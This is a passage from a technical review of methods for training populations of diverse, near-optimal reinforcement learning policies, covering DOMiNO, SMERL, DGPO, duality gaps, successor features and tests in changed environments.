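| +1 | 2 and 1.8 | 1.8 | all |
| 0 | 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 | $p\ge 0.5$ |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.45 | $p\ge 0.75$ |
| −1 | 0 and −0.2 | 0 | only $p=1$ |
| −2 | −1 and −1.2 | −0.9 | none |

So a value of $\alpha$ means little unless the zero of the reward scale is meaningful. One alternative is to allow a fixed loss, $v_i\ge v^*-\varepsilon$. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't affect this rule, but multiplying them all by ten does. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio. Another alternative is to set the target directly. *DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this, with targets of −2.5 and −37 in two of its tasks, where a ratio below one would have failed.

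### When no weight gives the right answer

In the same example, with no constant added, suppose the first policy always chooses $a$. If we describe each policy by its $p$, the squared distance between the two is $(1-p)^2$. The best second policy has the lowest $p$ that qualifies, $\tfrac12$, which gives a diversity of 0.25.

The second policy's task value exceeds the threshold by $0.2p-0.1$, so its Lagrangian is

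$$L(p,\mu)=(1-p)^2+\mu\,(0.2p-0.1).$$

For any fixed $\mu$ this is a convex function of $p$, so its maximum is at an end of the range. It equals $1-0.1\mu$ at $p=0$ and $0.1\mu$ at $p=1$. When $\mu<5$, the best choice is $p=0$, which breaks the constraint. When $\mu>5$, the best choice is $p=1$, a copy of the first policy. At $\mu=5$ both ends score 0.5, while the right answer, $p=\tfrac12$, scores 0.25, the lowest of any $p$. So no weight $\mu$ makes $p=\tfrac12$ the best choice.

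The minimum of this maximum over $\mu$ is 0.5, which is the *dual value* of the problem. The *duality gap* is the difference between the dual value and the true best value, here $0.5-0.25$. The dual value describes an average over two policies. If half of the training rounds produce $p=0$ and the other half $p=1$, the average task value is 0.9 and the average diversity is 0.5. But a single policy with the average behaviour has $p=\tfrac12$ and a diversity of only 0.25.

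Training can oscillate as a result. Suppose the algorithm fully optimizes the policy after each change of the multiplier. Just below $\mu=5$ it returns "always $b$", which earns only 0.8, so the multiplier rises past 5. The algorithm then returns "always $a$", which earns more than required, and the multiplier falls again. Updating the policy and the multiplier together in small steps doesn't remove the problem. If $p$ drifts slightly below $\tfrac12$, the second policy is further from the first, so the push away from it grows and $p$ drifts further.

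If the multiplier stays bounded, the long-run average of the task value is at least the threshold, even when many of the individual policies fall below it. A running average over a long window can therefore meet the threshold even if the policy saved at the end of training breaks the constraint or is a copy of another policy.

### The scalarization fallacy

The gap exists because the diversity objective is convex. Diverse Successive Policies uses diversity rewards that don't depend on the policy being trained, so the objective for each new policy is linear. If we replace $(1-p)^2$ with $1-p$ in the example, the best qualifying policy still has $p=\tfrac12$, and its diversity is now 0.5. At $\mu=5$ the Lagrangian equals 0.5 for every $p$, so there is no gap, but the weight still doesn't single out $p=\tfrac12$.

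Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why this happens in constrained MDPs generally. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. His example has a main reward and a second reward whose average must be at least zero. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and otherwise on the right, and only its first step counts. Starting on the right earns 1 under both rewards, and staying on the left earns 0 under both. Moving from left to right earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. The best policy moves right with probability 0.25, which earns an average main reward of 0.4. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint always stays, and it earns 0.2. If we give the second reward a weight of 1 and add it to the main reward, moving and staying are worth the same, so an ordinary algorithm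 may return either.

Zahavy and colleagues use the term *scalarization fallacy*, which they credit to Szepesvári, for the belief that one can find the optimal multiplier, fix it, and solve the resulting ordinary problem. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play avoids losing on average if the opponent can respond. Similarly, the solution of the constrained problem must be a best choice for the optimal multiplier, and changing the multiplier must not lower $L$.

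Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) say in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that, for constrained problems with ordinary linear rewards, multiplier training is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy because there is no duality gap. The ties above show that training can still end with the wrong policy, even though the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value.

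DOMiNO has less theoretical support because the theorem for convex MDPs doesn't cover its diversity objectives. Zahavy and colleagues extend the game behind that theorem with a third player, which updates the multipliers. They say a proof that this game solves the constrained problem is outside the paper's scope.

The choice of diversity objective can close the gap. With the Van der Waals objective and $\ell_0=0.55$, diversity in the example peaks at $p=0.45$, which narrowly violates the constraint, so the best policy that satisfies it is still $p=\tfrac12$. The objective is concave near this point, and at $\mu\approx0.62$ the policy with $p=\tfrac12$ is the best choice overall. Above $\ell_0\approx0.58$ the gap returns because the objective behaves more like the plain square. A suitable $\ell_0$ can therefore make the multiplier work as intended, in addition to setting the spacing.

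### Fixed weights and switches

There are simpler ways to combine the two rewards. The best known is SMERL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds a diversity bonus only while a policy meets the near-optimality constraint. Zahavy and colleagues compare DOMiNO with this rule, with a reversed version of it, and with a fixed weighted sum:

| Rule | Reward for each policy | Designer chooses |
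|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $c_e\,r+(1-c_e)\,r_d$ | $c_e$ |
| SMERL | $r$, plus $c_d\,r_d$ while the constraint is met | $\alpha$ and $c_d$ |
| Reverse SMERL | $c_d\,r_d$, plus $r$ while the constraint is broken | $\alpha$ and $c_d$ |
| DOMiNO | $\sigma(u)\,r+(1-\sigma(u))\,r_d$, with $u$ adjusted | $\alpha$ |

In the two-action example with squared distance, the best policy under a weighted sum is $p=0$ when $c_e$ is below $\tfrac56$ and $p=1$ when it is above. No value of $c_e$ makes an intermediate policy best. Ghasemi and colleagues saw a similar jump, with reward dropping sharply at a high diversity weight.

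The two switching rules can reach $p=\tfrac12$, but only with a suitable $c_d$. Suppose training takes small steps along the gradient. When the constraint is met, SMERL's task reward pushes $p$ up by $0.2$ and its diversity reward pushes $p$ down by $2c_d(1-p)$. At $p=\tfrac12$ the downward push equals $c_d$, so it is larger if $c_d>0.2$. The policy then stays near the threshold, because below it only the task reward remains. If $c_d$ is smaller, the policy continues to $p=1$ and becomes a copy.

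Even a larger $c_d$ doesn't always prevent copying. With $c_d=0.5$, a policy that starts above $p=0.8$ still moves to $p=1$, because the diversity push is weak when policies are close together.

Reverse SMERL has the opposite requirement because its diversity reward is always on. When a policy drops below the threshold, the task reward must be strong enough to overcome the diversity reward. At $p=\tfrac12$ this requires $c_d<0.2$. With a larger $c_d$, the policy continues to $p=0$ and earns 80% of the best value. If $c_d$ is badly chosen, SMERL loses diversity and reverse SMERL loses task performance.

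In this example, the switches hold the policy at $p=\tfrac12$ with a suitable $c_d$, whereas the multiplier can oscillate. The multiplier's main advantage is practical, since it has no $c_d$ to tune.

### Results on the standing walker

Zahavy and colleagues compared all four rules by training ten policies on the standing walker. Every rule used the same diversity reward, based on the distance to the nearest policy, so the comparison tests only how the rules combine the rewards. They varied $\alpha$, $c_e$ and $c_d$, and plotted each population's task reward against its diversity over five training runs.

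The weighted sum jumped from diverse populations that did badly at the task to good ones with little diversity, as in the example. DOMiNO's populations had the highest diversity found for a given task reward and changed smoothly with $\alpha$. SMERL could match them with a good choice of $c_d$, but many other choices gave worse populations. Once tuned, Reverse SMERL also did about as well as the multiplier.

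The multiplier's main advantage appeared when the population size changed. For SMERL, $c_d=0.5$ worked best with ten policies, but at every other size tested, the policies maximized only the task reward and showed no diversity. SMERL fails the same way in the two-action example when $c_d$ is too small. DOMiNO needed no retuning. For a given $\alpha$, its populations earned about the same task reward whatever their size, although neighbouring policies were closer together in larger populations.

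These results suggest that the multiplier is the more convenient rule, but they don't show that it finds better populations than a well-tuned SMERL. Zahavy and colleagues don't claim that DOMiNO beats earlier methods, and they tested their own version of SMERL, which used DOMiNO's diversity reward. In later tests in changed environments, SMERL with $c_d=1$ also performed close to DOMiNO.

These reports show that DOMiNO's populations meet the constraint, and they don't show the oscillation from the two-action example. This may be because a walker can differ in many ways without losing much task reward. For example, it can lift either leg without losing much height, whereas the second policy in the two-action example can differ only by choosing the worse action. Zahavy and colleagues report that all but one of the walker policies in the earlier Diverse Successive Policies experiments met the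 90% threshold.

Lowering $\alpha$ usually increased diversity, but not always on the walking task. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the multiplier tends to find policies that only just meet the threshold, and that there may be fewer stable ways to walk half as well. Even so, every policy that qualifies at $\alpha=0.9$ also qualifies at $\alpha=0.5$, so the best achievable diversity cannot fall when $\alpha$ does. If the measured diversity falls, the optimization has failed to find a more diverse population that is still allowed.

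### Constraining diversity instead

One can also reverse the problem and maximize task reward subject to a minimum level of diversity. In the two-action example, requiring $(1-p)^2\ge0.25$ gives the same second policy, $p=\tfrac12$. The two formulations differ when the task has few good solutions. If $r(b)$ were 0 instead of 0.8, the diversity constraint would still force $p\le\tfrac12$, and the second policy would earn at most half of the best value. The near-optimality constraint would instead keep $p\ge0.9$. The designer therefore has to choose whether to sacrifice reward or diversity when the two conflict.

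Reversing the problem doesn't remove the duality gap. The Lagrangian is still a weighted sum of task value and diversity. When diversity has a weight of 0.2, $p=0$ and $p=1$ tie, and $p=\tfrac12$ is the worst choice.

Chen and colleagues use both versions in DGPO. At first, training maximizes the task reward while requiring a minimum diversity $\delta$. Once the policies reach a target return, it maximizes diversity while requiring that return. The diversity reward comes from a classifier that guesses which policy is running:

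$$r_d=\min_{z'\ne z}\log\frac{q(z\mid s)}{q(z\mid s)+q(z'\mid s)},$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to policy $z$ in state $s$. The reward compares the policy with whichever other policy is easiest to confuse with it in that state. It is $\log\tfrac12$ if the classifier finds the two equally likely and close to 0 if it can rule the other one out.

DGPO switches its rewards on and off instead of using an adjustable multiplier. If diversity is below $\delta$, the policies receive only the diversity reward, at double strength if the return has reached the target. If diversity is sufficient but the return is too low, they receive only the task reward. If both requirements are met, they receive both rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates their two constrained problems, which training can't in theory solve at the same time. In their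 runs, the two stages didn't overlap.

The formulas average both return and diversity over the population, so strong policies can offset a weak one in meeting the return requirement. Applying the constraint $v_i\ge\alpha v^*$ to every $i$ prevents this.

Chen and colleagues tested DGPO on two small navigation tasks with a known number of solutions. In one, an agent starts in the middle of four landmarks and must reach any one of them. In the other, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, a task with two optimal solutions. DGPO found all the solutions in both tasks. So did the reward-switching method mentioned earlier, but DGPO converged more than 1.7 times as fast on the first task and 15 times as fast on the second. SMERL found only one solution in each.

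According to Chen and colleagues, SMERL explores only around the first good solution it finds. A policy at one landmark would have to give up reward on its way to another, and SMERL removes the diversity bonus as soon as the reward drops too far. DGPO requires diversity from the start, which can send policies to separate landmarks before any has settled. When Chen and colleagues removed this requirement and trained three policies on the harder task, the policies found only one solution. When they kept the requirement but removed the later stage, the final diversity was lower than with the full method.

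These experiments support requiring diversity early when good solutions are far apart. They are weaker evidence against SMERL itself, because it is sensitive to $c_d$. SMERL did much better on the standing walker, perhaps because policies there can move gradually from one way of standing to another.

### Several thresholds at once

A single threshold on the total reward doesn't control which part of the task a policy does worse on. Suppose a robot's reward has two parts, progress and smooth movement, and the best policy earns 1 from each. With $\alpha=0.9$, a policy can keep all of its progress reward and lose 20% of its smoothness reward. On a real robot, that loss could turn a usable gait into one that damages the motors.

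Cheng and colleagues therefore give each group of rewards its own optimality ratio and multiplier. The diversity reward is weighted by $1-\max_j\sigma(u_j)$, where $j$ runs over the groups, so a single broken constraint can suppress it. For example, if the three multiplier weights are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, diversity has a weight of 0.05. The weights no longer have to add up to one, because each group keeps its own $\sigma(u_j)$. The printed multiplier loss has the wrong sign for gradient descent, so minimizing it would lower the weight on a reward whose constraint is broken.

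Several constraints can contradict each other. If one reward function gives 1 for $a$ and another gives 1 for $b$, no policy can reach 90% of the maximum for each. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by taking all the thresholds from one expert trained on all the task rewards together. If that expert has $p=\tfrac12$, both thresholds are 0.45, and every policy with $p$ between 0.45 and 0.55 qualifies. This requires the values to be nonnegative, which their reward functions ensure.

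Requiring deterministic policies would make the problem much harder. Szepesvári points out that designers may want them because randomized decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. A deterministic policy that meets one threshold is easy to find, because some optimal policy is deterministic. But he proves that even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet two thresholds is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. The proof is based on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

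Cheng and colleagues tested their method on Solo12, a four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints. The robot had six seconds to reach a target beyond a low box. One group of rewards measured how close it came to the target position and direction. Another penalized jerky actions, large forces, tilting and contact with anything but the feet. A third encouraged a style the task didn't require, such as facing the target. With ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for these groups, some simulated policies jumped onto the box and others went around it. When $\ell_0$ was small, they all took the shortest path over the box. The real robot also went over the box or around it on either side, depending on the policy.

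Looser constraints produced more diversity in a wider search over three values for each ratio and four for $\ell_0$. But the ratios didn't work independently. Meeting the first two constraints pushed the style reward well above its own threshold, so lowering the style ratio had less effect than intended. The second group was the hardest to control. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because its reward is a product of several terms, so a low value of any one lowers the whole reward.

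### When the weights keep changing

A changing multiplier also makes learning harder, because a network's predictions of the combined reward's value become wrong whenever the multiplier changes. DOMiNO predicts task value and diversity value separately and combines them afterwards. Zahavy and colleagues found this more stable because the two values can be on different scales.

Girstl and colleagues go further and use successor features for the prediction, in an algorithm called SafeDSR. Their problem has a task reward and a cost that must stay within a budget. One network predicts the successor features $\psi(s,a)$ for each state and action. If the reward and cost are weighted sums of the features, with weights $w_r$ and $w_c$, the agent can choose the action with the highest

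$$w_r\cdot\psi(s,a)-\mu\,w_c\cdot\psi(s,a).$$

The multiplier $\mu$ rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. A new $\mu$ changes the choice of action immediately, with no need to retrain the network that predicts $\psi$ first.

Girstl and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where an agent had to cross one, two or three rooms without spending more than five steps in forbidden areas. With one room, SafeDSR reached the goal within this limit in about 70% of episodes by the end of training, while two existing methods exceeded 80%. Only SafeDSR exceeded 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. A version that learned the value of the combined reward did much worse with two rooms, though it improved a lot with longer training. The difference between SafeDSR and the existing methods is not all due to successor features, because the researchers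 tuned SafeDSR but used default settings for the other methods, which they suspect also explored too little.

They also changed the shape of the forbidden areas after training. Relearning only the reward and cost weights was enough to shift the agent's paths towards the new safe region.

This separation might suit diverse populations well. If the task reward is also a weighted sum of the features, a policy's successor features give both its task value and its distance from the other policies. Each new diversity reward is then a new set of weights. Girstl and colleagues didn't test this, since they trained a single policy without a diversity reward. SafeDSR also works only with a limited set of discrete actions, while the walkers and robots above need continuous ones.

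## Training the population

The diversity objective and the multipliers determine each policy's reward, given every policy's successor features and task value. The algorithm has to estimate these features and values from experience, and they change as the policies learn. Diverse Successive Policies avoids most of this difficulty by finishing each policy before starting the next. DOMiNO trains all the policies together and updates its estimates during training.

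### One policy at a time

Diverse Successive Policies needs a reward for the constraint, normally the task reward, and a formula that turns stored successor features into a diversity reward. The algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the task reward alone. Store its successor features and take its value as $v^*$.
2. Compute the next policy's diversity reward from the stored successor features.
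3. Train a new policy, starting from fresh network parameters, to maximize that reward while keeping its task value above $\alpha v^*$.
4. Run the finished policy and average the features along the way to get its $\psi$.
5. Add the policy and its $\psi$ to the population, and raise $v^*$ if the new policy beats it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the population is large enough.

Nearly all the work is in step 3. The agent adjusts its multiplier every 30 steps, using a running average of the task reward over recent episodes. This average starts at zero for each new policy, which puts the policy below the threshold, so the weight on the task reward increases until the policy can do the task.

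Step 5 corrects a poor first estimate of $v^*$, but only for later policies. Suppose the first policy earns 0.8, a later one earns 1, and $\alpha=0.9$. The threshold then rises from 0.72 to 0.9. The first policy no longer meets it, and the algorithm never retrains that policy.

The constraint can use a reward other than the task reward. Zahavy and colleagues also trained a simulated cheetah without a task reward, using the discrimination reward in the constraint and the robustness reward as the diversity reward. The cheetah learned to run forwards, then backwards, and then to jump in various ways.

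### All policies at once

DOMiNO uses a single neural network whose input is the state and a label $z$ from 1 to $n$, which selects the policy. The policies therefore share most of their parameters. In the version that Zahavy and colleagues used for most experiments, training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each episode, pick a label at random and follow that policy to the end. Store the experience with its label.
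2. Draw a batch of 40-step stretches of experience, some new and many more from storage.
3. Compute the diversity reward at each step from the current features and the running averages of all the policies' features.
4. For each of the two rewards, compute how much better each action turned out than the network predicted. This difference is the action's *advantage*.
5. Mix the two advantages, using the policy's multiplier to set the weights, and make actions with a positive mixed advantage more likely. Improve the network's predictions of both rewards as well.
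6. Update the multipliers from the running averages of task value, leaving the first policy's multiplier fixed.
7. Move the running averages slightly towards the new features and rewards.

Stored experience comes from older versions of the policies, which chose actions with different probabilities. A standard correction called V-trace accounts for this in step 4.

On the walker and dog tasks, the averages in step 7 follow

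$$\tilde\psi_i\leftarrow 0.99\,\tilde\psi_i+0.01\,\phi,\qquad \tilde v_i\leftarrow 0.9\,\tilde v_i+0.1\,r .$$

The reward average covers roughly the last 10 updates because the multiplier has to respond to the policy's current performance. The feature average covers roughly the last 100, since the diversity reward needs a steadier reference point.

### Cost, order and moving targets

Zahavy and colleagues argue that training the policies in parallel needs less experience, because it solves one problem for the whole population instead of a new one for each policy. This is plausible, since a shared network has to learn to balance only once, but they didn't run a controlled comparison. Diverse Successive Policies used eight million environment steps for eight policies. DOMiNO's learner processed 20 million frames for a whole population, which may include frames replayed from storage.

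Training one policy at a time also takes more wall-clock time, because each policy must finish training before the next can start. But it allows another policy to be added at any time without affecting the rest, whereas DOMiNO requires the number of policies, $n$, to be fixed from the start.

The order of training matters because finished policies stay fixed. In the four-policy example, where each policy is a position between 0 and 1, suppose each new policy goes as far as possible from its nearest predecessor. If the first is at 0, the second goes to 1, the third to $\tfrac12$ and the fourth to $\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac34$. The smallest gap is then $\tfrac14$, whereas joint training could move the third policy and increase the smallest gap to $\tfrac13$. If the first policy is at $\tfrac12$, the second can be at most $\tfrac12$ away, whereas joint training could place the two policies 1 apart.

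Something similar happened on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. The first policy moved in one direction, say clockwise, and the second moved in the other. Later policies were harder to tell apart by eye.

Finished policies give the next one a fixed target. Under either correlation reward, only the multiplier changes while a policy trains. In DOMiNO, every policy's reward also depends on policies that are still learning. The reward drifts as those policies change, and it jumps when a policy's nearest neighbour changes. For example, with policies at 0, $p$ and 1, the middle policy's reward changes direction at $p=\tfrac12$. Each time the policy crosses this midpoint, the network's predictions of future diversity reward are suddenly wrong.

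The running averages also lag. If a policy suddenly changes its behaviour, its average takes 69 updates to move halfway to the new value with a decay factor of 0.99. Until the average catches up, the other policies are rewarded for differing from the policy's old behaviour. A slower average makes the reward steadier but more outdated.

### Average or discounted features

Both algorithms estimate average-case successor features by averaging over episodes, which were 1,000 steps long in the 2021 experiments. The policies in those experiments settled into a regular movement after about 50 steps, so only about 5% of the samples came from before then.

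Discounting gives the start of an episode far more weight than the rest. With $\gamma=0.99$, everything after step 500 has less than 1% of the total weight. In the earlier example of a robot that has to get up, two walkers could therefore score well on diversity by getting up differently and then walking the same way. In the 2021 experiments, discounted features overemphasized the beginning and gave less diversity over the whole episode.

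Zahavy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions of DOMiNO in their experiments. This is likely because the discounted version predicts each policy's successor features from the *current* state. A new discounted sum therefore starts at every state in the episode, so differences late in the episode count too. They did not test this explanation.

Predicting successor features works in the same way as predicting value. Before the factor $1-\gamma$, the discounted sum of features from state $s$ satisfies

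$$\psi(s)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\psi(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the usual equation for a value function with a feature vector in place of the reward. At each step, training moves the network's prediction for $s$ towards $\phi(s,a)+\gamma\psi(s')$. The agent can learn this from short stretches of experience, without waiting for a long average to settle.

The standard update treats the target as a constant, although the same network produces it, and this can make the predictions oscillate or diverge. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) instead minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the target by adjusting both. This introduces a bias when the environment is random. If $s$ can lead to either of two states, the squared error is smaller when the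 predictions for those two states are similar, so training pulls them together even if their true values differ. If the target is averaged over $N$ sampled next states, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but this requires being able to repeat the same action from the same state.

Their method achieved the highest final return in all five test domains. The tests reused old policies on new tasks, so they didn't measure whether the method helps train a diverse population. Accurate predictions could matter even more in that training, because DOMiNO's reward uses the difference between two policies' successor features. When the policies are close, a small error in either policy's features can reverse the direction of that difference.

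### Which differences count

DOMiNO compares policies only by their average features, so the choice of $\phi$ determines which differences count. In the cube-pushing task of Braun and colleagues, $\phi$ contains only the cube's position on the table. Five policies therefore count as diverse if they push the cube in five directions, but not if they differ only in how they hold the arm.

Braun and colleagues also show what can happen without such a choice. They pretrained policies with DIAYN, whose classifier received the full state of the robot and the cube. The policies learned to wave the arm through empty space in distinguishable ways, and in the data they illustrate, only one episode moved the cube. Restricting the classifier to the cube's state doesn't necessarily help. Until a policy learns to touch the cube, the cube's position varies only through random resets, and the classifier tends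 to fit this noise.

When nobody knows which features to choose, the network's own activations are a possible substitute. In the DOMiNO comparison described earlier, training on activations instead of joint features reduced the diversity measured in joint features by 17%. Training on joint features instead of activations reduced the diversity measured in activations by 9%.

The comparison doesn't include a population trained without a diversity reward, so we can't tell how much of the remaining diversity is due to that reward. The two scores in network features are hard to compare because they come from different trained networks, which may not use the same scale. Neither percentage measures whether a person would find the differences meaningful.

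### When training finds no alternatives

Even with suitable features, a diversity reward can only reinforce behaviour that training has already tried. Braun and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm on four tasks, with five training runs for each:

| Task | Policies | $\alpha$ | What counts as different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a rod past six cylinders | 10 | 0.8 | The rod's path |
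| Push a cube as far as possible | 5 | 0.8 | The cube's position |
| Press a button | 5 | 0.5 | Contact forces and joint angles |
| Flip a cube | 5 | 0.5 | Contact forces on the cube |

DOMiNO did well at the tasks overall but found little diversity. Most of its policies steered the rod around the outside of the obstacles. On the button task, all five policies in a run often pressed with the same part of the arm. That part varied between runs, so several solutions were available, but each run kept to the one it found first.

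Braun and colleagues blame the tasks themselves. The cube doesn't move until the robot touches it, so small changes to the arm's movement often have no effect on the features. Changing how the policy presses the button usually lowers the reward during the switch. The multiplier then gives the task reward more weight, which pulls the policy back to its original solution. Chen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why SMERL found only one landmark.

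Trajectory First starts with a search over whole movements. It describes each movement by a smooth curve with four or five control points, and this curve sets the robot's commands for the entire episode. The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES samples several versions of each curve, keeps the best ones, and shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution towards them. Changing a single control point alters a whole stretch of movement, so the search can jump from one solution to another.

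The search scores each curve by its task reward and by the logarithm of its distance from the nearest other curve's movement, and adjusts the weights of these two terms with a multiplier. It measures the distance separately at each time step, so the same path at two different speeds can count as two behaviours. This does less harm here than in a final objective, because the second stage uses average features.

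The second stage uses DOMiNO's objective to train policies that, unlike a fixed list of commands, can react to what happens. Half of each training batch comes from new experience and half from the best quarter of the movements the search found for each policy.

Braun and colleagues also changed the estimate of $v^*$ to the highest value that any policy has reached. This estimate never falls, whereas DOMiNO's falls whenever the first policy gets worse. On its own, the change could be risky, because if the true best value is 1 and one lucky estimate reaches 1.12, then $\alpha=0.9$ puts the threshold at about 1.01, and no policy can meet it again. The running averages make such an estimate less likely.

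Trajectory First reached 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest alternative, with a similar task reward and the same total number of environment steps. The alternatives were DOMiNO, DOMiNO with random noise in the network's parameters, and DIAYN followed by DOMiNO. All three also used the new estimate of $v^*$ and the other stabilizing changes. Parameter noise helped with the rod, but on the button task it caused so many collisions that the policies learned to avoid the box.

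Removing one component at a time showed which of them mattered:

- Without a diversity reward in the second stage, the policies lost their diversity even though they started from diverse movements.
- Mixing the search data into every batch gave much higher reward and diversity than first imitating the data and then running DOMiNO.
- Updating the policy eight times per environment step instead of once significantly improved performance on the cube task. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the moving target, because a slow policy falls behind rewards that keep changing.
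- Returning to DOMiNO's estimate of $v^*$ lowered the task reward. Braun and colleagues are inconsistent about diversity, saying in one place that it fell too and in another that the estimate had no effect on it.

Starting $v^*$ at the best value from the search also made the results worse. Braun and colleagues suggest that a low threshold gives the policies time to become different before the task reward dominates. For the four-legged robot, Cheng and colleagues instead used an expert's value as the threshold and trained on task reward alone at first. Both choices could be reasonable, because a robot that has learned to climb over a box may still be able to shift gradually to going around it, while a policy that has learned to press with its elbow has no gradual way to switch to its hand.

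When Braun and colleagues greatly increased the collision penalty on the button task, DOMiNO's policies stopped touching anything and earned almost no reward, while all the Trajectory First policies still pressed the button.

These results are good evidence that exploration limited DOMiNO on these tasks. The 1.5 figure is a less certain measure of how much the search helps, because Braun and colleagues tuned their own method and DOMiNO separately but ran the other two alternatives with DOMiNO's settings.

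### Asking for behaviours by name

In all of these methods, training decides which behaviours the population contains. Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, let the user request them. One network receives the state and a vector $z$ of desired average features, and for every $z$ it has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{d_\pi}[\phi(s,a)]=z .$$

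For a two-legged robot, $\phi$ might record which feet touch the ground. Given the request $z=(0.1,\,0.6)$, the robot should then walk with its first foot on the ground 10% of the time and its second foot 60%.

Each request has its own target, so no policy's reward depends on the other policies. The argument against separate rewards doesn't apply because the user has already decided which policy does what. The constraint is also linear in the occupancy, which avoids the duality gap that the squared distance created.

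However, nothing keeps the policies near-optimal. In one test, the reward favours moving forwards and the features are the robot's velocity, so a policy can move backwards on request only by doing badly at the task. The user also needs few enough features to cover the range of requests. The paper's examples use one, two or four features, while DOMiNO's walkers use all their joint positions and velocities.

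To train the network, Grillotti and colleagues allow a small distance $\delta$ between the average features and $z$, and bound that distance using discounted successor features:

$$\big\|\mathbb E[\phi]-z\big\|\ \le\ \mathbb E_s\big\|(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z)-z\big\| .$$

This holds because $(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z)$, averaged over the states the policy visits, equals the policy's average features, and the length of an average vector can't exceed the average length of the vectors. Keeping the right side below $\delta$ is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot alternates between standing on its left leg for 500 steps and on its right leg for 500. Its long-run average matches the request $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ exactly. But at the start of a left-leg phase with $\gamma=0.99$, its discounted features are about $(0.99,\,0.01)$, which is 0.7 away from the request. The bound therefore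 favours policies that change legs often.

The policy maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,V(s,z)-\lambda\,\big\|(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z)-z\big\|,$$

where $V$ is the predicted return. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the output of another network, which learns to predict from $s$ and $z$ whether the policy is missing the request by more than $\delta$. The algorithm can also reuse each stored step with other random values of $z$, because the step's reward and features are the same whatever the request was.

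Grillotti and colleagues report that their method produced 15% more diverse behaviour and 38% higher performance than other methods on six simulated locomotion tasks. The performance advantage is easier to interpret here because the user chooses in advance which behaviours to compare.

### Learning from a fixed data set

All the methods above let the policies try out new behaviour. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023), Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues instead trained policies using only a fixed data set. They replaced the threshold $\alpha v^*$ with an *imitation constraint*, a limit on how far each policy's occupancy may diverge from an expert's.

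Since we can't run a new policy to measure its successor features, we have to reweight the data instead. If $d_D$ is the share of the data in each state-action pair, then

$$\psi_\pi=\sum_{s,a}d_D(s,a)\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\,\phi(s,a).$$

In the two-action example, suppose 80% of the data are $a$. To estimate the features of a policy with $p=\tfrac12$, we give each $a$ a weight of 0.625 and each $b$ a weight of 2.5. In larger problems the fraction is unknown, and we have to estimate it during training.

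*Dual-Force* (2025) builds on this work by using DOMiNO's Van der Waals objective. A classifier-based diversity reward is hard to estimate without new experience, which can make training unstable. The Van der Waals objective needs only successor features, which come from the same weights as the multipliers for the imitation constraint.

*Dual-Force* also loosens the constraint. According to the paper, the earlier method compared states and actions with those of a fixed expert, while the new one is designed to compare only states. In the one-state example, if the expert has $p=0.8$, constraining both states and actions keeps every policy's $p$ near 0.8, but constraining only states allows every policy, because they all spend their time in the same state.

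Reweighting can't represent a policy that chooses $b$ if $b$ never occurs in the data. If $b$ makes up only 1% of the data, a policy with $p=\tfrac12$ needs a weight of 50 on each example of $b$, so half of the estimate depends on 1% of the samples.

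## Tests in changed environments

To test whether a diverse population copes better with a changed environment, researchers train it in one set of conditions, change the conditions, and compare its performance with a single policy's. The result depends on how they pick a policy from the population, since a good policy helps only if they can identify it.

### What SMERL assumes

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, designed SMERL for a problem they call *few-shot robustness*. The agent trains in a single environment. It then gets a few episodes in a changed environment, with the same states and actions, and has to settle on one policy. The ideal population $\Pi$ solves

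$$\max_{\Pi}\ \min_{M'\in S}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ R_{M'}(\pi),$$

where $S$ is the set of possible changed environments and $R_{M'}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M'$. The inner maximum assumes that the agent can find the best policy in its population.

SMERL never sees the environments in $S$, so it can't optimize this directly. Kumar and colleagues argue that diversity among near-optimal policies achieves the same goal if the best policy for each changed environment meets two conditions. Its return in the training environment must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and it must produce the same distribution of trajectories in both environments. Their example is a walk through a forest. If something blocks the shortest path, a slightly longer one becomes the best, and the obstacle doesn't change what happens along it.

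Every near-optimal deterministic policy is the best one for some environment in $S$. The simplest such environment keeps the original dynamics and rewards only the actions that the policy takes. A population that is optimal throughout $S$ may therefore need all of these policies, and the proof assumes that it is large enough to include them. With ten states and two actions, there can be up to 1,024 such policies. The experiments used five or six, so the theorem explains the idea behind SMERL but guarantees little about the results.

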